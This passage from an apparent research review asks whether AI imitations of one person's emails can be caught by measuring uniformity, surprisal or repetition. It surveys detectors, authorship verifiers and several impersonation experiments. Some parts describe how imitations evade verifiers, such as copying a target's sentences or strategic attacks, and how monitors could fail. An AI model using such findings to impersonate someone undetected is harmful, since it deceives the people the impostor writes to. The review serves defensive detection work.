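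Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct solutions. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained. Emails can't be marked right or wrong in this way, but writing can get better as it becomes less varied. Another model rated stories by Think and Instruct above the base model's more than 97% of the time.

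Between the base model and the final Think model, variety of meaning in the stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Detecting an impostor by counting repeated words could therefore fail, because by that measure training made the model more varied. The same training may partly explain why Zeng and Nini's imitations repeated their own words less than the real people did.

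### Was the sameness there from the start?

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that fine-tuning mostly reveals a sameness already present after pretraining. The paper first examines four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families and finds that answers to the same prompt were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Later training stages added little to this similarity, and nearly the same prompts produced the most uniform answers throughout.

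Then they tried to change what a model converges on. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The model already had a clear favourite metaphor for four of those topics, such as a river for time. Adding one example of the favourite raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one example of an odd comparison, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

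Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That conclusion is too strong, because in their own follow-up, five to seven copies of the odd time metaphor were enough for the model to pick it up. SFT could therefore also have introduced the Elias habit, which had 3,053 stories behind it.

Their tests on base models are harder to dismiss. Given a plain opening such as "Here is a metaphor about time", the Llama base model compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it compared time to a river in 87% of its responses. With the same addition, the Olmo 3 base model compared time to a thief in 85% of its responses. Neither model had been fine-tuned, so the cheerful opening alone was enough to produce the clichés.

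Parikh found a similar pattern with single words. Among the answers that the 105 models gave most often in each category, untuned base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. But ranking an answer first is different from giving it nearly every time. In the larger Olmo model that Parikh tested, the share of answers matching the overall favourite went from 23% before SFT to 54% after it, and then barely moved. (Part of that jump is the model learning to answer the question at all.)

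So pretraining seems to supply many of the favourites, and later training makes the model return to them more reliably. But Fortier and colleagues tested only metaphors on five topics and didn't examine the pretraining text, so we still don't know where the favourites come from. Word frequency doesn't explain them well, since Parikh found that the winning answer was the most common word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories.

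### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

The best-known evidence that language models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, which tested more than 70 models and reported 25 of them in detail. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each from every model, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The average similarity between a model's 50 answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

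Answers from different models were nearly as alike. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by different companies in different countries, reached 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, the two used some identical phrases. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average.

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* describes its comparison with answers to unrelated prompts as only a reference for scale, not a matched baseline. The figure of eight models also lacks a matched baseline. The 50 answers would come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, and they could all come from one if every model were entirely distinctive. Nobody knows where 25 different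 people would fall in that range.

The river metaphor was also a favourable example for showing low variety, because time was among the least diverse of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They re-examined answers from 43 of the original models and found that 90% compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving, supposedly the second main cluster. That refutes the claim of two clusters, but the answers were still very similar.

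Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the repetition itself in 15 mostly newer models, with an average within-model similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result. Some of the effect also remained under their stricter baseline, which used answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. This comparison is still rough, because each original pair came from a single model while the different-idea pairs came from a pool of many, so shared phrasing could account for some of the gap.

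Schaeffer and colleagues make the stronger case about how much the similarity scores prove, but they don't show that models are as varied as people, and say so. Other work does include people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises a study by Wenger and Kenett, who gave models and humans standard creativity tests. The models' answers were much more alike than the humans', even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. Parikh's census avoids similarity scores by counting identical words. In 18 of the 20 categories with human data, the models' most common answer made up a larger share of responses than the people's did, averaging 69% against 36%. The exceptions were occupations, where the shares were almost equal, and countries, where most of the American participants named their own.

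Together, these results are good evidence that models give a narrower range of answers than a group of people does. It is less clear whether the evidence applies to style. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared answers to unrelated prompts and found a typical similarity of 0.111 when one model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did. Having the same author made almost no difference, so these embeddings would be close to useless for telling whether Dan wrote something.

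### From one prompt to one person

Dan's monitor depends on how much one person's answers vary, but the human figures here again pool many people. One person may be as predictable as a model. If Dan had to name a tree on eight separate mornings, he might well say oak every time.

Dan also never answers the same prompt fifty times. He writes to different people about different things, and much of his variety comes from that. For any measure of style, the total variance across his emails has two parts:

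- total variance = average variance within an occasion + variance between the averages for different occasions

Repeatedly sampling a model's response to the same request measures only the variation within one occasion. A model could write nearly the same email each time it got that request and still change its style when the request changed.

In the earlier example, suppose the variance of Dan's sentence lengths is 42.5, of which 30 comes from the occasion and 12.5 from mood and chance. A completely collapsed model that followed the occasions perfectly would have a variance of 30. Dan's variance would be only 1.4 times as large, so by the formula in the previous section, a monitor would need about 205 emails from each of them to detect the difference reliably. If the model also ignored the occasion, its variance would be zero, and a handful of emails would be enough to detect it. We can't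 distinguish these two models by sampling one prompt repeatedly.

An impostor will usually also show the model some of Dan's emails, and examples change what a model converges on. When Fortier and colleagues gave a base model nature-themed metaphors as examples, its own metaphors shifted towards mist, seeds and fog. Less conventional examples also made its answers moderately more varied. Dan's emails might similarly add variety to the model's imitation of his style, or they might just replace the typical assistant's email with a typical Dan email.

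There is some reason to expect a model imitating Dan to keep writing his typical email. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for an even spread of options, models returned the same option in more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the spread correctly. A model might likewise describe Dan as curt with his team and long-winded about budgets, but write all his emails at medium length.

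*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that output can also be more diverse than the human writing it is supposed to match, depending on the model and the data. If Dan has sent the same three-line update every Monday for years, a model that rewords it each week varies too much. To find out whether a model varies too little or too much, researchers have to compare several imitations of the same person with that person's own texts.

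## Is a single imitation more uniform than the real person's writing?

An imitation usually looks more uniform than the real person's writing when the monitor measures surprisal. If the monitor counts repeated words instead, the imitation often looks less uniform, because people may reuse their own words more than models do.

### Nine numbers from one text

Much of the evidence for uniformity comes from detectors of AI text in general. Basani and Chen call theirs DivEye. A scoring model, usually GPT-2, gives each token in the text a surprisal, which produces a list of numbers about as long as the text. Perplexity reduces that list to its average. DivEye reduces it to nine numbers:

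- the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the surprisals
- the mean and variance of the changes from one token to the next, ΔS(t) = S(t) − S(t − 1)
- the variance, entropy and autocorrelation of the changes in those changes, Δ²S(t) = ΔS(t) − ΔS(t − 1)

Skewness is high when a text has mostly ordinary words and a few very surprising ones. Entropy here measures how evenly the values spread over a set of bins, and autocorrelation measures how closely each value relates to the next. A classifier trained on labelled human and machine texts uses the nine numbers together to predict whether a human or a machine wrote a text.

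The first four features ignore the order of the words. Suppose two eight-word texts have these surprisals:

- 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5
- 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5

Both lists have a mean of 3 and a variance of about 4.6, so the first four features don't distinguish them. But the first text changes level once, while the second jumps up or down at every word. The variance of the changes is about 2.3 for the first and 18.3 for the second, about eight times as large.

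The mean change in surprisal, one of DivEye's nine features, is 4/7 for both texts. The changes add up to the last surprisal minus the first, because the ones in between cancel, so the mean depends only on those two values and the length of the text. Basani and Chen list this feature among the most influential of the nine, which suggests that the classifier partly relies on how long the texts are or where they break off.

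Word order seems to help, though. On a mixed collection of texts from many models and genres, the four features that ignore word order gave an AUROC of 0.82, and all nine gave 0.88. Five detectors that reduce a text to a single score reached between 0.67 and 0.75 on the same collection. That comparison favors DivEye, because its classifier had trained on examples from the collection and the five detectors had not. BiScope, which also trains a classifier, reached 0.86.

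Basani and Chen also removed each feature in turn and retrained the classifier. Removing the entropy of the second-order changes lowered AUROC by 0.026, while removing the mean surprisal lowered it by only 0.001. Mean surprisal may still be informative despite the small drop. Texts with a high mean surprisal probably tend to have a high variance too, so the classifier can recover much of the missing information from the other eight features.

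They attribute the gap to language models picking words to maximise likelihood, whereas people make spontaneous choices. This isn't quite right, because a perfectly pretrained model would produce text as surprising as its training data. The gap has to come from the model's imperfections, later training or the sampling settings, so its size has to be measured.

Basani and Chen compared 200 human essays with 200 essays by GPT-4 Turbo on comparable topics. The machine essays had lower average surprisal, and their surprisal also varied less within each essay. This is the most direct evidence here that a single machine-written text is more uniform. However, their method, DivEye, needs a fair amount of text. Its AUROC was 0.62 on 10-token fragments and reached 0.88 only at 256 tokens. A twenty-word request for a password is much closer in length to the 10-token fragments.

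### The least likely words

A stock phrase like "please find attached the latest version" has the same surprisals whichever person or chatbot writes it. Such phrases fill much of a business email, so they dilute any difference between writers in the average. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks separately at the least likely 15% of tokens in each text.

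They compared human news articles with continuations by Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and scored both with an older model, GPT-J. They used each token's probability and its log rank, which is the logarithm of the token's place in a list of all possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely.

| Tokens | Mean probability, human | Mean probability, AI | Mean log rank, human | Mean log rank, AI |
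|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely 15% | 0.0016 | 0.0155 | 4.63 | 3.04 |
| The other 85% | 0.380 | 0.524 | 0.71 | 0.26 |

The AI's least likely tokens were on average 9.7 times as probable as the human articles' least likely tokens, while the rest of its tokens were only 1.4 times as probable as the human ones. If the logarithms are natural, a typical unlikely token ranked about 100th in the human articles and about 20th in the AI's.

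The gap per token is therefore largest among the unlikely words, but most of the total comes from the other tokens. The unlikely words contribute 0.15 × 1.59, or about 0.24, to the average difference in log rank, and the other tokens contribute 0.85 × 0.45, or about 0.38. A detector that uses only the unlikely words gets a clearer signal from each one but discards more than half of the overall difference.

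This may be why the selection doesn't always help. On Reddit posts, it raised the average AUROC of Guo and colleagues' main detector from 0.889 to 0.956 across 12 models. But for GPT-4 Turbo, the only one of the 12 that came from a commercial chatbot, it lowered the AUROC from 0.953 to 0.889. The AUROC also fell slightly for Llama 3, the model used for the table above.

The detector did better on newer chatbots. On scientific abstracts, it reached an AUROC of 0.941 for GPT-5 and 0.928 for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.730 and 0.781 for the plain average of log-probabilities. So text from these models was still more predictable than human text, but a monitor using only average perplexity would miss a lot of it.

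### Imitations that match the style

None of those texts imitated a particular person. Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, asked whether an imitation can match a person's style and still be too predictable. They had five open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families imitate students' essay writing, using 1,000 students for each model and kind of prompt. They then used a verifier to judge whether each imitation and the student's own text came from the same person.

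| What the prompt contained | Imitations accepted as the author's |
|---|---|
| Statistics about the author's style | 3% to 7% |
| The author's longest paragraph | 68% to 95% |
| The author's two longest paragraphs | 91% to 100% |
| The first half of an essay, to continue | 97% to 100% |

The ranges cover the five models. Describing someone's punctuation and favourite word pairs barely helped the models imitate them, but most imitations were accepted when the models were given two paragraphs of the person's real writing.

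Even so, the imitations remained easy to predict. Jemama and Kumar scored the texts with GPT-2 and found an average perplexity of 29.5 for human essays and 15.2 for imitations. A typical token in an imitation was roughly twice as probable as one in a human essay. (Elsewhere the paper gives the average for imitations as 15.1 and 16.07, without explaining the difference.) A monitor that flagged every text with a perplexity of 20 or less would detect about 90% of the imitations and wrongly flag 10% to 15% of the human essays.

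With the last kind of prompt, a model could copy the half-essay into its answer, and the verifier would then be comparing the author's writing with itself. Jemama and Kumar told the models not to repeat the passage, and they describe the test pair as a human essay and its continuation. That suggests they scored only the new text, but they don't say that they checked for copying.

Copying would inflate the acceptance rate of 97% to 100%. It doesn't explain the low perplexity well, because human sentences in the output would probably raise its perplexity towards the human figure. The gap also appears without continuations. Jemama and Kumar report perplexity by prompt for their two Llama models, whose imitations based on two paragraphs averaged 16.4 and 15.2.

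The verifier is a bigger problem. Its "same author" examples were the first and last 500 words of a single essay, so the two excerpts shared a topic as well as an author. It also relied partly on general-purpose embeddings, which mostly capture meaning. An imitation could therefore pass by staying on topic, so saying that these imitations "matched the author's style" overstates what they did.

Besides, perplexity is an average. The imitations were more predictable than human essays, but Jemama and Kumar didn't report the variance, so we can't tell whether the imitations' surprisal varied less from word to word. The human average also combines essays by many people. Some students wrote essays with a perplexity below 20, and Dan may write like them.

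*Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) compared AI imitations of specific people with those people's own writing. Three chatbots wrote poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The prompts gave only a name and a topic. The table shows median perplexity, calculated with a larger version of GPT-2.

| Target | Real texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
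|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitman | 82 | 59 | 69 | 83 |
| Wordsworth | 111 | 62 | 100 | 111 |
| Trump | 65 | 38 | 52 | 32 |
| Obama | 64 | 28 | 25 | 18 |

Ten of the twelve imitations had lower perplexity, meaning they were more predictable, than the real person's writing. Both exceptions came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matched the two poets almost exactly but was the furthest from the two presidents. So the same model's perplexity can look human in one genre and very artificial in another.

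Claude's poems matched the median, but a classifier that used perplexity, readability and psychological measures such as emotional tone still separated them from the real poems with 95% to 96% accuracy. The tweets are a less fair comparison because the chatbots wrote only about economics and healthcare, and policy talk is probably easier to predict than a typical Trump tweet.

### GPT-4o against six verifiers

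Zeng and Nini came closer to Dan's situation, because their targets were ordinary people writing emails, text messages and tweets. The emails came from 76 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Another 46 people supplied the text messages and 60 the tweets. The experiment had four steps:

1. For each genre, they picked one person at random and used that person's writing as the source text.
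2. They gave GPT-4o the source text along with real writing by a target, and told it to rewrite the source so that the target seemed to have written it.
3. Six verifiers compared the result with the target's known texts.
4. A calibration step turned each verifier's score into a log-likelihood ratio, which is negative when the evidence favours someone other than the target.

The researchers tried four kinds of prompt. The simplest was a one-sentence instruction. In the second, GPT-4o wrote detailed instructions for imitating the target and then followed them. The third told it to act as an expert mimic and to watch for features such as punctuation, rare words and misspellings. The most elaborate had it propose three plans, vote on them, write five drafts from the winning plan and vote on the drafts.

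Three of the verifiers (n-gram tracing, the ranking-based impostors method and LambdaG) don't use neural networks. The impostors method brings in other people's texts for comparison, while LambdaG builds a statistical model of the target's grammar and compares it with models of other people's grammar. For all three, Zeng and Nini replaced most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels so that the verifiers couldn't rely on topic. The other three (AdHominem, LUAR and STAR) use neural networks and worked on the unaltered text.

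Most of GPT-4o's imitations failed. The great majority of the average log-likelihood ratios were negative, whichever prompt it received, and the elaborate prompts had no consistent advantage over the single-sentence prompt. STAR gave the strongest evidence against the imitations, while AdHominem's scores were close to zero and so gave little evidence either way. The evidence against the imitations was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails.

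Zeng and Nini found that some verifiers rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than genuine writing by someone other than the target. On the emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations, and n-gram tracing's was 40% higher.

Those increases are relative. Since a rejection rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR can have rejected at most 59% (100/1.69) of genuine emails by the wrong person. For n-gram tracing, the limit is about 71%. The imitations looked easy to catch partly because these methods were poor at telling Enron employees apart.

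LambdaG and the impostors method went the other way and rejected imitations slightly less often than they rejected real people. A possible reason is that both compare the questioned text with writing by other people as well as by the target. Text that sounds like a machine is unlike Dan, but it is also unlike everyone else, so its strangeness partly cancels out. N-gram tracing, LUAR and STAR measure only how far the text is from Dan, and anything strange will be far away. (AdHominem doesn't use other people's writing either and was still undecided, so this can't be the whole story.)

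The rejections are limited evidence of how well AI can imitate a person, for two reasons. First, GPT-4o was rewriting another person's text, and some of that person's habits may have survived. A verifier that detected them would be right to reject the result, but this wouldn't show much about how well GPT-4o can write as Dan from scratch. Second, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Zeng and Nini tested only prompting. Gupta and Ishihara describe it as contested whether imitations can evade verifiers, and cite more strategic attacks with open models that succeeded up to 78% of the time.

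### More varied than the target

To explain why some verifiers did so well, Zeng and Nini measured repetition in three ways: the type-token ratio, the entropy of the words, and the size of the text after compression. Entropy is high when a text uses many different words about equally often. Compression programs store a repeated string once and point back to it, so a repetitive text shrinks more.

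By all three measures and in all three genres, the imitations were less repetitive than the target's own writing. Zeng and Nini attribute this to people's habit of reusing their favourite words and constructions. That explanation fits the result for n-gram tracing, which depends on recurring strings. GPT-4o may have copied the general sound of a person's emails without reusing enough of that person's stock phrases.

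The email result is the most convincing because the cleaned version of the Enron collection leaves out signatures and routine greetings, so the remaining repetition was in what people actually wrote. The tweet result is more doubtful. Zeng and Nini replaced every username with "userid" and every link with a single placeholder, which makes human tweets look more repetitive. If GPT-4o dropped some of these placeholders when it rewrote the source, that alone would have increased its lexical diversity.

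The single source text is another concern. GPT-4o may have preserved the source's level of repetition, and the source may have happened to be more varied than the typical target's writing. A randomly chosen source would be more varied about half the time in one genre and about one time in eight in all three, so chance is a possible but not very likely explanation. ChatGPT's vocabulary was also more varied than the human writers' in the essays that Kendro and colleagues collected, where there was no source text to rewrite.

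The prompts can't explain much either. The two most detailed ones included an instruction to pay attention to rare words, which might have encouraged GPT-4o to use a wider vocabulary. But the imitations from the one-sentence prompt, which had no such instruction, were also more varied than the real texts.

### Why other studies found the opposite

Zeng and Nini's result goes against most of the literature. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and concluded that researchers "almost universally" find AI text less lexically diverse than human text. It cites seven studies that found this and two that found the opposite. In a tenth study, by Herbold and colleagues, essays by GPT-3.5 were less diverse than human essays, while essays by GPT-4 were more diverse.

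That comparison is the best evidence that the generation of the model matters, since both models were compared with the same human essays on the same measure. A difference between generations would also explain the apparent consensus, because 25 of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5. But a study's publication year is a poor guide to how good its models were. One of the seven studies that found lower diversity dates from 2025, yet it included BloomZ, an older open model whose output was short and repetitive.

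Differences in text length could explain some of the disagreement. A long AI answer will look repetitive beside a short human one when measured by type-token ratio. One of the seven studies, *How Close Is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023), found that the human answers were shorter. Any study that compared raw ratios when the human answers were shorter would have exaggerated the difference. Zeng and Nini cut all texts to the same length before measuring, so this problem doesn't affect their result.

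Repetition across a collection should also not be mistaken for repetition within a single text. Alsadhan measured the ratio of distinct words to total words across all 300 poems in each set, and found 0.115 for the real Whitman and 0.054 to 0.102 for the three chatbots. The chatbots' ratios could be lower even if no imitation repeated a word within itself, as long as the poems kept using the same words as one another.

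Genre is a plausible explanation that researchers have hardly tested. Most of the reviewed studies used scientific texts, news articles or essays, where writers try not to repeat themselves. People take less care in text messages. A model that alternates between "however" and "that said" might therefore seem repetitive compared with a good journalist but unusually varied compared with a colleague who begins every message with "so". Terčon and Dobrovoljc found only one study that compared genres extensively, and email was among the rarer genres.

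They also found that no study had examined how the language changes with the prompt, although nine had used more than one. The prompt may matter, because in two of the studies detectors performed notably worse when the model had rephrased a human text than when it had written one from a title. Rewriting seems to preserve some human features, perhaps including repetition. If so, rewriting should have made Zeng and Nini's imitations look more human, so rewriting in general can't easily explain their result.

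Model generation therefore has the best support, length explains some of the older results, and genre and prompting remain open.

### Predictable without being repetitive

A text can have both high lexical diversity and low surprisal, because it can keep using new words while choosing the most obvious one each time. Lexical diversity compares a word with the rest of the text, while surprisal compares it with what people usually write at that point.

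Suppose Dan writes:

> Quick one. Staging is wedged again. Can you kick staging? If staging stays wedged, ping me.

And suppose a model that has read some of his emails writes:

> Quick one: the staging environment is down again. Could you please restart it when possible? Thanks.

Dan's text and the imitation each have sixteen words. Dan uses "staging" three times and "wedged" twice, so he has thirteen different words and a type-token ratio of 0.81. The imitation never repeats a word, so its ratio is 1. But its wording is more predictable, because "down", "restart" and "when possible" are what most people would write there, while Dan's "wedged" and "kick" are not. The imitation copies the opening that anyone would notice but leaves out "wedged", which Dan uses whenever a server breaks.

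Repetition makes the human text easier to predict. Once "staging" has appeared twice, a good scoring model gives it a higher probability the third time. In the studies that found higher perplexity for people, the unusual choices must have raised perplexity more than the repetition lowered it.

This account fits the results, but it is still an inference. None of these studies measured both surprisal and repetition in the same imitations of ordinary people. The closest comparison comes from two experiments that used different targets and prompts. GPT-4o's tweets were more predictable than the target's in Alsadhan's experiment and less repetitive than the target's in Zeng and Nini's. Text with a wide vocabulary can also be uniform in other ways. Terčon and Dobrovoljc report that a 2023 study by Zindela found higher lexical diversity in AI text but much less variation in sentence length.

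If Dan's monitor treated low lexical diversity as a sign of a machine, it would flag his email about staging and let the imitation through. A better rule would look for emails that are both more predictable and less repetitive than Dan's usual writing, comparing texts of the same length with the same scoring model. Sixteen words would be far too few for that. Even with a few hundred, the monitor would need data on how much Dan's own emails vary on both measures, because an average from students or Enron employees doesn't show what is unusual for him.

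## Do repeated imitations resemble each other more than a person's own texts do?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. A direct test needs many texts by one person, many imitations of that person, and a comparison of how much each set varies. Published experiments leave out at least one of these. In the closest experiment, Gupta and Ishihara had six recent models imitate Amazon reviewers, but the results showed more about copying than about variety.

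### Six models imitate 100 reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara randomly split the six reviews by each of their 100 unusually consistent reviewers into two groups of three. For each group, a model read the three reviews and wrote a new one of 600 to 900 words about a kind of product they didn't cover. It did this twice, once with a simple prompt telling it to learn the writing style and once with a longer prompt that called it an expert mimic and told it not to copy any sentences or phrases. Each model therefore wrote four imitations of each person, and the models wrote 2,400 in all.

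An imitation succeeded if its distance from the examples in the LUAR style embedding was below the threshold of 0.265.

| Model | Average distance | Success, simple prompt | Success, longer prompt | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 29% | 36% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 3% | 0% | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.449 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
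| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.458 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper prints an overall distance of 0.435 for GPT 5.2 Pro, but its figures for the two prompts average 0.458.)

Two reviews by different people were 0.371 apart on average, and only Gemini's imitations were closer to their targets than that. But even Gemini's success rate is overstated, because the threshold suits reviewers in general and these 100 people were unusually consistent, with their own reviews only 0.131 apart. A monitor with this information could set a tighter threshold for them and reject more of Gemini's imitations.

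### Copied sentences

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Gupta and Ishihara compared sentences in the imitations with sentences in the examples, partly by counting shared runs of three words. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and an imitation replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". The two sentences share five of the ten distinct three-word runs they contain, which gives a Jaccard score of 0.5. Identical sentences score 1.

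The human baseline compares each person's first three reviews with the other three. It therefore checks three human reviews per person against three examples, while each model wrote only two imitations per person with each prompt. To adjust for this difference, the table multiplies the human counts by two thirds.

| Writer | Identical sentences (simple / longer prompt) | Jaccard score above 0.3 (simple / longer prompt) |
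|---|---|---|
| Humans, adjusted | 39 | 77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 743 / 690 | 2,037 / 2,018 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 34 / 47 | 98 / 171 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38 / 2 | 95 / 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 / 17 | 24 / 35 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 13 / 1 | 35 / 4 |
| GPT 5.2 | 2 / 3 | 14 / 17 |

With the simple prompt, Gemini copied 3.7 sentences per review word for word, about 19 times the rate at which people repeated themselves. Telling it not to copy made little difference.

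Gupta and Ishihara conclude that every model except Gemini reused phrases less than the humans did. After the adjustment, that holds for Claude and the two GPT models, but DeepSeek and Grok (with the simple prompt) reused whole sentences about as often as people. All five were well below the adjusted human count for looser resemblances, where sentences matched in 50% to 69% of their characters.

So most of these models repeated too little of the person's phrasing, much as GPT-4o's imitations repeated too few words in Zeng and Nini's experiment. Gupta and Ishihara suggest that low overlap may mean that a model had learned a person's patterns and didn't need to copy their phrasing. That is hard to reconcile with imitations that were as far from their targets as a stranger's reviews. When the longer prompt cut Grok's identical sentences from 38 to 2, its average distance also rose from 0.447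 to 0.532. The longer prompt differed in other ways too, but the rise in distance is what we'd expect if some repetition is part of a person's style.

Dan's monitor could look for copying by searching his archive for each sentence of a new email. Unlike a variance test, this works on a single message. But a few hundred emails offer far more chances of an innocent match than three reviews do, and Dan has probably written "let me know if you have any questions" many times. The monitor would have to count only long or unusual sentences, and its archive would have to include the emails that the impostor's model had seen.

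Copying also makes imitations resemble the archive, but not necessarily each other. If a model copies a different handful of Dan's sentences each time, its imitations reproduce some of the real variety in his writing. They could pass a variance test and still be easy to catch with a text search.

### What a scatter plot can show about spread

The only evidence about variety in this experiment comes from plots. Gupta and Ishihara used t-SNE to reduce the LUAR embeddings to two dimensions and plotted each review as a point. The reviews by Gemini, Claude and the two GPT models covered about as wide an area as the human reviews, while those by Grok and DeepSeek formed tighter clusters. Gupta and Ishihara take this as a sign that the first four models can produce a wider range of styles.

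Unfortunately, t-SNE is poorly suited to showing how spread out a set of texts is. It starts by giving each text i a weight for every other text j:

- weight of j for text i is proportional to exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the two texts, and σ is a scale that t-SNE sets separately for each text so that every text has about the same effective number of neighbours. The algorithm then arranges the points on the page to reproduce the weights as closely as possible.

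Suppose one model's reviews lie half as far apart as another's, and both groups are far from everything else. Halving every distance d makes t-SNE halve σ too, so d/σ and all the weights stay the same, and the two groups would appear about the same size in the plot. Four models that look as varied as people could therefore be much less varied in the embedding itself. The compact clusters for Grok and DeepSeek may be meaningful, since each model contributed 400 points, but their area can't be converted into a variance.

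The plot also pools imitations of 100 people. Its wide spread of points could come from a model that varies its imitations of each person, or from one that imitates each person in nearly the same way every time but makes the 100 people differ from each other. Gupta and Ishihara had four imitations of each person but don't report how far apart those four were.

UMAP, a similar method, has the same problem and also gives a different picture each time it runs. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* dealt with this randomness by running UMAP thirty times with each of 13 embedding models and averaging the distances from each group's centre. The researchers chose two dimensions because clusters there matched the three kinds of text (novels, bus stories and imitations) about as well as clusters in the full embeddings did. That supports using the plot to tell groups apart,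 but it doesn't establish that a group twice as spread out in the embedding will be twice as spread out in the plot.

### Consistent writers are easier to imitate

Some people were much easier to imitate than others, and the best predictor was how consistent their own reviews were. For each model, Gupta and Ishihara ranked the 100 people by how far apart their own reviews were and by how far the imitations were from the examples. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and between 0.38 and 0.45 for Grok and the GPT models. For DeepSeek it was 0.23, which could be due to chance. People with unusual styles were not reliably harder or easier to imitate.

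Part of this correlation may come from the way they measured it. In an embedding where cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, as it is for lists scaled to length 1, the average distance from an imitation to three examples has two parts:

- average distance = distance from the imitation to the examples' centre + the examples' own scatter

For three examples, the second part is a third of the average distance between them, or about 0.03 for the most consistent person in the study and 0.05 for the least consistent. If the researchers averaged over the examples, an equally good imitation would score 0.02 worse for the least consistent person than for the most consistent. Gupta and Ishihara used LUAR to measure both consistency and success. When they tested whether similar topics helped, they avoided this kind of overlap by measuring topic with separate tools.

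Still, the effect is probably real. Three examples that vary widely are a worse guide to someone's typical style than three similar ones. The study also covered only the 100 most consistent of 2,144 reviewers, and such a narrow range of consistency usually weakens a correlation.

This makes unusually low variation hardest to detect for the people whom models imitate best. Suppose a model's imitations of anyone have a variance of 10 in mean sentence length. Dan's own emails have a variance of 42.5, so by the formula for comparing variances, a test needs about 13 emails from each source for an 80% detection rate at a 5% false positive rate. If the finance director's emails have a variance of 12, the same test needs about 740 from each.

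A uniform writer has one advantage, because an ordinary verifier can use a stricter threshold for someone whose genuine emails are all alike. The finance director's monitor should use that kind of verifier instead of measuring variance.

### One model against a crowd

The claim that AI writing varies less than human writing rests mostly on comparisons between one model and many people. *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (O'Sullivan, 2025) compared 250 short stories by paid online workers, 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 50 by Llama 3 70B. Each story answered one of two prompts, in which a human creates an artificial human and either the creator or someone else falls in love with it.

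O'Sullivan measured style with Burrows' Delta, a standard tool in literary studies:

1. Count how often each of the 100 most frequent words appears in each story, as a share of the story's words.
2. Convert each share to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average for the whole collection.
3. For two stories, take the absolute difference between the z-scores for each word, and average over the 100 words.

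A tree diagram and a scatter plot of these distances showed tight clusters for each model and a loose one for the people. GPT-4's stories clustered more tightly than GPT-3.5's. The scatter plot used multidimensional scaling, which preserves the distances as closely as possible, so its clusters are better evidence of spread than those in a t-SNE plot. But O'Sullivan judged the spread by eye and gave no number for it.

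None of the models was imitating anyone, so the result does not directly bear on impersonation. A bigger problem is that the human texts again come from many writers.

The Amazon reviews give an idea of how much this matters. Because LUAR distances behave like variances, the average distance between reviews by different people splits into two parts:

- 0.371 (different people) = 0.197 (variation within one person) + 0.174 (differences between people)

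A model that varied as much as one typical reviewer would therefore have only 53% of the crowd's spread. It would look very uniform compared with the crowd, even though its variation would be normal compared with Dan's. The 53% is only a rough guide, because the share will differ for Burrows' Delta and LUAR is trained to push different authors' texts apart. Still, a model has to be much more uniform than a crowd before its uniformity is evidence that it varies less than one person.

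Story length could add to the difference. The instructions allowed 150 to 500 words, and by chance alone, word frequencies vary about 1.8 times as much (the square root of 500/150) in 150-word stories as in 500-word ones. Converting counts to z-scores doesn't remove that noise. If the workers wrote shorter stories than the models, as people paid by the task might, their stories would look more varied partly because of their length.

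O'Sullivan recommends caution because the prompts were narrow, and firmly rejects using such methods to accuse students of cheating. One reason is that a student's style changes with time, task and help from others, so a departure from earlier work isn't evidence of misconduct. Dan's style can change for the same reasons, so a departure from his earlier writing isn't evidence that an AI is impersonating him.

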